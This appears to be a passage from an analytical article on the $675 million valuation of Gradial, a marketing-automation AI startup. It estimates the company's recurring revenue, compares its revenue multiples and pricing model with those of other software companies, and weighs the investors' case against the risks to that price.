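Employment has fallen most sharply among young people. The number of IPA agency employees aged 25 and under fell by 19.2 percent in a year, from 3,632 to 2,936. This group made up less than 14 percent of staff but accounted for 38 percent of the total fall in employment. Some of the decline came from employees turning 26, but agencies did not hire enough younger people to replace them. The share of agencies with graduate trainees or apprentices fell from 56 to 43 percent. In the United States, workers aged 20 to 24 hold 6.5 percent of jobs in advertising and public relations, down from 10.5 percent in 2019, according to government data that EMARKETER cites from Adweek.

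AI agents can't have caused most of this decline. The Media Leader reports that young people made up 17.4 percent of British agency staff three years before the latest census. Their share had fallen to 13.6 percent by September 2024 and to 11.8 percent a year later. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came before September 2024, when Gradial was a small startup with only seed funding. Agencies that are short of money often stop hiring beginners first. Agents could still keep those jobs from coming back when business improves, because tagging images and filling in templates are tasks an agency would give to a beginner.

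White told The Current that graduates "coming out of Stanford" don't want to spend hours copying text between systems. He is surely right, but people also learn a company's rules by building its pages, and Gradial's customers will need reviewers who know those rules well enough to catch an agent's mistakes. A bank could have beginners check drafts alongside an experienced reviewer, though this would use up some of the hours the bank bought the software to save.

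## What would have to be true for $675 million to be a fair price?

A price of $675 million is reasonable if Gradial had about $30 million or more of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in June 2026 and can increase it to roughly $400 million in five years. The price also depends on customers renewing and on Gradial not spending too much of that revenue on language models. Gradial hasn't published its ARR, so any figure for June 2026 is an estimate.

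### How much revenue Gradial might have

Gradial says its ARR grew tenfold "off of a substantial enterprise base". That could mean growth from $500,000 to $5 million or from $5 million to $50 million, and a startup might consider either base substantial. Gradial's March 2025 claim that revenue had grown thirtyfold in 2024 has the same weakness. The company had seven employees early that year, so it probably started with very little revenue.

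The only investor to hint at an amount is Madrona, which writes of "Three years and tens of millions in revenue". If this means yearly revenue, ARR was probably at least $20 million. If it means everything Gradial had earned since 2023, ARR was probably higher, because revenue lags behind ARR in a fast-growing company. Suppose ARR rises at a steady rate from $5 million to $50 million over twelve months. The company earns

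(50 − 5) / ln 10 = $19.5 million

during that year. Gradial would therefore have needed ARR of nearly $50 million to have earned $20 million in total, unless most of its growth came early in the year. Madrona may also have used "revenue" loosely for signed contracts, which would allow a lower figure.

Latka's *How Gradial CEO Doug Tallmadge grew Gradial to $3.7M revenue*, a page in a database of software companies, gives revenue of $3.7 million and 34 employees for July 2025. Tenfold growth from there would mean about $37 million. The headcount falls between the 20 people Gradial had in March 2025 and the roughly 50 it had that December. But the page also gives a valuation of $11.2 million, less than Gradial had already raised, and states elsewhere that the company had raised nothing. The revenue figure is therefore weak evidence, although it is consistent with Madrona's phrase.

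### The price per dollar of revenue

Dividing the valuation by ARR gives a multiple, which lets investors compare companies of different sizes. Comparing Gradial with listed companies takes two adjustments. *Clouded Judgement 11.19.26* (Ball, 2026), a newsletter on software shares, uses enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash, and divides it by the revenue projected for the next twelve months instead of current ARR.

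If $675 million is post-money, subtracting the new $65 million gives Gradial an enterprise value of about $610 million, ignoring any debt and any cash left from earlier rounds. If its ARR starts at A and grows at a steady percentage rate to g times A over the next year, revenue for that year is A × (g − 1) / ln g.

The ARR figures below are assumptions.

| Assumed ARR, June 2026 | Highest possible ARR a year earlier | $675 million divided by ARR | Forward multiple if ARR doubles | Forward multiple if ARR triples |
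|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| $30 million | $3 million | 22.5 | 14 | 11 |
| $50 million | $5 million | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.7 |

If the $675 million is pre-money, the multiples of ARR are about a tenth higher.

In November 2026, the median listed software company in Ball's survey traded at 4.3 times its projected revenue. The median was 12.0 for companies expected to grow by more than 22 percent, 5.8 for those growing by 15 to 22 percent and 3.3 for slower ones. If Gradial has $30 million of ARR and triples it in a year, it would cost slightly less per dollar of future revenue than the typical fast-growing listed company. If it has $20 million and only doubles it, it would cost nearly twice as much as that listed company. Gradial's shares are also harder to sell than listed ones, which is a reason to pay less for them.

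A company doesn't earn a higher multiple just by selling marketing software. Blossom Street Ventures' *SaaS Multiples Index* (2026) compares enterprise value with the previous year's revenue. In August, HubSpot traded at 3.2 times revenue even though its revenue had grown almost 20 percent. Salesforce traded at 4.7 times revenue and Wix, which sells website-building software, at 2.1. Shopify, whose revenue had grown 34 percent, traded at 14.1 times. Gradial's price therefore depends on how long it can grow much faster than HubSpot.

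The Series C may have been a better bargain than the Series B. If Gradial's ARR grew tenfold in a year at a steady rate, it grew about 3.2 times in six months. The company's valuation rose only 1.93 times between December and June, so the price per dollar of ARR would have fallen by about 39 percent, whatever the level of ARR.

### Other private companies

Madrona compares Gradial with Cursor, the coding program. In November 2025, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced a funding round at a valuation of $29.3 billion and reported annualized revenue of just over $1 billion, a multiple of about 29. At $30 million of ARR, Gradial's multiple would be lower, but Cursor already had more than thirty times that revenue. The Cursor round also came before software shares fell in early 2026.

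The closest large deal in marketing is Profound's September round, which Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins co-led at nearly double the company's February valuation, according to Stanciuc's *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility* (2026). Profound sells brands visibility in AI answers, which is only part of Gradial's business, yet its valuation is 2.7 times Gradial's. AirOps, another company in that market, raised $40 million in a Series B led by Greylock in November 2025, according to Everything-PR's *AirOps* (2026). Gradial raised a similar amount, $35 million, in its own Series B a month later.

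Compared with these rounds, Gradial's price looks unexceptional for its market. But without revenue figures, we can't tell whether investors paid more per dollar of sales for Profound than for Gradial. If investors are overpaying for companies that sell visibility in AI answers, a comparison with Profound could make an inflated price for Gradial look fair.

Airtable, which sells software for building databases and workflows, is a less favorable comparison. Its investors valued it at more than $11 billion in 2021, but in 2026 it agreed to sell itself to the Italian company Bending Spoons for $1.3 billion. Law360's *$1.3B Airtable Deal Highlights Software M&A Revival* connects the deal to a sharp reset in private valuations and says AI is adding to the pressure on software companies to sell. Gradial is growing because of AI, so it may escape that pressure, but Airtable's case shows that a high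 valuation in one funding round does little to protect a company's later sale price.

The huge totals for AI investment also don't mean that a marketing startup could raise money easily. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reports that three companies account for $377 billion of the $410 billion in funding raised by the IA40, Madrona's list of private AI companies. Gradial's $65 million equals about 0.2 percent of the remaining $33 billion. Seattle's venture funding was falling when Gradial raised its money, so plentiful capital is a poor explanation for its valuation. Still, some investors who couldn't buy shares in the leading AI labs may have bid up the price of smaller AI companies instead.

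### What it would take to triple the investors' money

If Gradial issued no more shares, a Series C investor would triple its money when the company sold for $2.03 billion, three times the June valuation. But Gradial will probably need more money or issue more shares to employees, and each new share reduces the existing investors' percentage. If two later rounds each sell 10 percent of the company, an old investor keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of its original stake. Tripling its money then requires a price of

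3 × $675 million / 0.81 = $2.5 billion.

The next table shows the ARR needed to reach these prices at different multiples. It treats ARR and revenue as equal, which is roughly right once growth slows.

| Multiple at the sale | Source of the multiple | ARR needed without dilution | ARR needed with dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | HubSpot, August 2026 | $633 million | $781 million |
| 4.3 | Median listed software company | $471 million | $581 million |
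| 5.8 | Listed companies growing 15 to 22 percent | $349 million | $431 million |
| 8 | Smartsheet, from Madrona's figures | $253 million | $313 million |
| 12 | Listed companies growing over 22 percent | $169 million | $208 million |

A multiple of 5.8 seems a fair assumption for a company that is still growing well but no longer doubling. To reach $431 million of ARR in five years, Gradial would have to grow by 70 percent a year from $30 million, 85 percent from $20 million or 54 percent from $50 million. If ARR tripled from $30 million to $90 million in the first year, Gradial would have to grow by only 48 percent a year over the next four. A few software companies have grown that fast, but most never do.

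Tripling money in five years is a return of about 25 percent a year, but an investor's successes also have to cover its losses. If an investor expects half of its companies to return nothing and wants to double its money overall, the other half must return four times the investment on average. With the same dilution, Gradial would need to sell for $3.3 billion and have ARR of about $575 million.

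The price can also be fair to Insight but too high for an employee who receives ordinary shares, because venture investors usually get their money back first in a sale. If Gradial sold for $200 million, the Series C investors' 9.6 percent stake would be worth about $19 million, but a standard right to be repaid first would return their full $65 million.

### Why ARR might mislead

Accounting rules don't define ARR, so companies have some freedom in what they count. If a bank pays $75,000 for a 90-day pilot, the seller could multiply that by four and report $300,000 of ARR, even though the bank hasn't agreed to pay anything after the third month. Gradial encourages 90-day pilots and has not explained how it counts them.

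A full contract is firmer but can still overstate demand. The listing *Gradial* on AWS Marketplace, AWS's online software store, offers a twelve-month contract for a set quantity of use, with no cancellations or refunds. A customer that uses half of what it bought still counts in full until the contract ends, when it might renew for less. One reviewer, whose company had removed or automated five to ten steps of a product launch, said there was "a lot of capability that we feel we did not utilize" and thought the product might suit larger businesses better. But the listing averages 4.5 out of 5 from 17 ratings, which doesn't suggest widespread disappointment.

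Gradial's growth makes renewals especially important. If ARR rose more than tenfold in a year, more than nine-tenths of it came from contracts that customers signed or enlarged during that year. With twelve-month terms, most of that revenue had not yet come up for renewal when Insight invested. Starting from $30 million in ARR, Gradial would have to sell $24 million of new contracts to grow 70 percent in a year if customers representing 10 percent of ARR left. If 30 percent left, it would have to sell $30 million, and it would need extra sales every year that losses stayed that high.

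A few large customers could also account for much of the ARR. If three companies pay $5 million each and smaller contracts make up the rest of the $30 million, losing one of the three would cut ARR by a sixth. At 22.5 times ARR, that customer would account for $112.5 million of the valuation. Gradial hasn't said how much its largest customers pay.

AWS is a special case because Gradial runs primarily on its infrastructure, according to AWS. If AWS paid Gradial $3 million a year and Gradial paid AWS $3 million a year for computing, the contract would add $3 million to ARR but bring in no net cash. That wouldn't be improper, and AWS seems to use the software heavily, but an investor would want to see both amounts.

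### Who pays when the agents work harder

Gradial's prices are private. The AWS listing shows a one-cent placeholder, and each customer negotiates a contract for a number of "units", which the listing doesn't define. In AdExchanger's *Gradial Is Ready To Unify The Marketing Workflow With Its AI Harness*, Doug Tallmadge said Gradial charges for marketing output instead of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI labs usually bill. Gradial's September 2026 post "Take the Meter Off the Marketer's Desk" argued that usage-based pricing turns personalization into a fight over costs, and recommended giving marketers capacity and finance chiefs predictable spending.

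Gradial therefore probably sells a year's capacity, measured in finished work. This would be common. Bain's *AI Pricing* says most pricing described as usage-based is a block of capacity with extra charges for exceeding it, and some "outcome" pricing depends on completed work rather than business results. It is not public whether Gradial charges customers who exceed their capacity.

Charging by output leaves Gradial with the risk that a job needs more computing than expected. Suppose the bank pays $600,000 a year for 6,000 pages, or $100 each, and the models and cloud services cost Gradial $20 per page. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, is 80 percent, which is normal for business software. That margin can fall while ARR stays at $600,000. If difficult designs need repeated attempts and the average cost rises to $50 per page, the margin falls to 50 percent. If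 the contract has no page limit and the bank makes 12,000 pages at the original cost per page, the margin falls to 60 percent.

If Gradial had $30 million of ARR and an 80 percent gross margin, its yearly gross profit would be $24 million, and the $675 million price would be 28 times that. At a 50 percent margin, the price would be 45 times gross profit. A multiple taken from conventional software companies is therefore too generous if Gradial's model costs are high.

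Gradial can control some of these costs by sending easy tasks to cheap models and reusing existing material. Tallmadge told AdExchanger that Gradial's newest feature assembles advertisements from approved backgrounds, text, logos and product pictures, and can produce the 1,500 or so versions a campaign might need. Ten backgrounds, ten headlines and fifteen offers make 1,500 combinations from 35 pieces. Combining them should cost much less than generating 1,500 new pictures, and Gradial keeps the difference if it charges for each finished advertisement.

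Large customers seem to like predictable bills. Activant Capital, an investment firm, cites a Piper Sandler survey in which only 16 percent of enterprises preferred to pay purely by consumption and 7 percent by outcome. *The AI monetization debate shifts again* (Poyar, 2026), a newsletter on software pricing, reports that sellers are nevertheless moving away from predictable bills. Even Cursor, Madrona's model for Gradial, replaced flat fees per user with a mix that includes usage charges. Its change points to the risk of charging a fixed price when customers use AI heavily.

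A compromise would keep Gradial's simple unit of sale and protect its margin. *You Are Not a Model*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), recommends showing customers how they used their capacity while billing in units other than tokens. It accepts that some sellers may have to pass on the cost of unusually expensive models. *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem* (Rajaram, 2026) also suggests combining usage fees with caps and lower costs. If Gradial adopted a cap, the bank could still plan its budget, but it would lose some of the freedom that the September post promises marketers.

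Competition could lower prices even if costs stay under control. Activant reports that Intercom, which sells customer service software, cut its price from $2 to 99 cents for each problem its Fin agent resolves. If Gradial had to make a similar cut, it would need to sell about twice as much work to earn the same revenue.

### The investors' case

Madrona calls its strategy for companies like Gradial "winning the wedge", which means starting with a narrow task that leads to a much larger market. Updating a corporate website is tedious and expensive, so a large company will try new software if it saves enough time. Once the agents have learned the company's rules and passed its security review, Gradial can offer to handle email, AI search and whole campaigns. Selling more to an existing customer usually costs less than finding a new one. If T-Mobile's savings are typical, a marketing chief can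 also use the savings from the first contract to justify a second.

Gradial could also draw on larger budgets than most software companies do. Its March 2025 press release described a market for manual business services worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that pays an agency $3 million a year to build pages might pay Gradial $1 million to do much of that work, though it wouldn't spend that much on a CMS add-on.

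At $600,000 each, ARR of $431 million would take about 720 customers. At $2 million each, it would take about 215, or roughly one in five of the 1,000 largest American companies. The second path is difficult but believable for a product that has already won several of the country's best-known brands, provided that customers use it for much more than their websites. Madrona also cites SpaceX's estimate of a $22.7 trillion market for AI in business, but that figure is too large to help judge whether Gradial's price is fair.

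Teddie Wardi of Insight says Gradial has built "a category-defining platform", and Sunny Gupta brings experience from Apptio. Madrona's partners know Gradial's customers and accounts far better than outsiders do, so the firm's decision to invest again is evidence that the price is fair, although existing investors also benefit when a new round raises the value of their earlier shares.

Madrona predicts that Gradial may outdo Smartsheet, which is the most optimistic outcome. Madrona says Smartsheet reached more than $1 billion in annual revenue, $200 million in free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) and a value of $8 billion. If Gradial also reached $8 billion, a Series C investor would get back 9.6 times its money after the dilution assumed above.

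### The case against the price

Smartsheet took nearly two decades to reach $1 billion in revenue, and software valuations have since fallen. At November's median multiple of 4.3 times revenue, a company with that revenue would be worth $4.3 billion instead of $8 billion. A Series C investor would still get back more than five times their money, so the lower multiple alone wouldn't ruin the investment. The bigger assumption is that Gradial will reach $1 billion in revenue, which few software companies do.

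To get there, Gradial would have to compete against strong rivals, including Adobe in page building and Profound in search visibility. Profound has $180 million of new money to spend.

Public investors have also lowered what they will pay for software companies. *The software companies most likely to go private in 2027 and beyond* (Chittum, 2026) describes a painful year for software shares that may help private equity firms find cheap acquisitions. If a company like Gradial can't go public, those firms are among its most likely buyers, and they will compare its price with those of other, discounted software companies.

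Gradial could therefore do well and still disappoint the people who invested at a $675 million valuation. Suppose its ARR grows from $30 million to $100 million, then growth slows and the company sells for 4.3 times revenue. The price would be $430 million, more than a third below the June valuation. The Series C investors would probably recover their $65 million by being paid first. An employee who joined after the round and received shares priced by the same method would have lost money on paper, even after helping to more than triple the company's sales.
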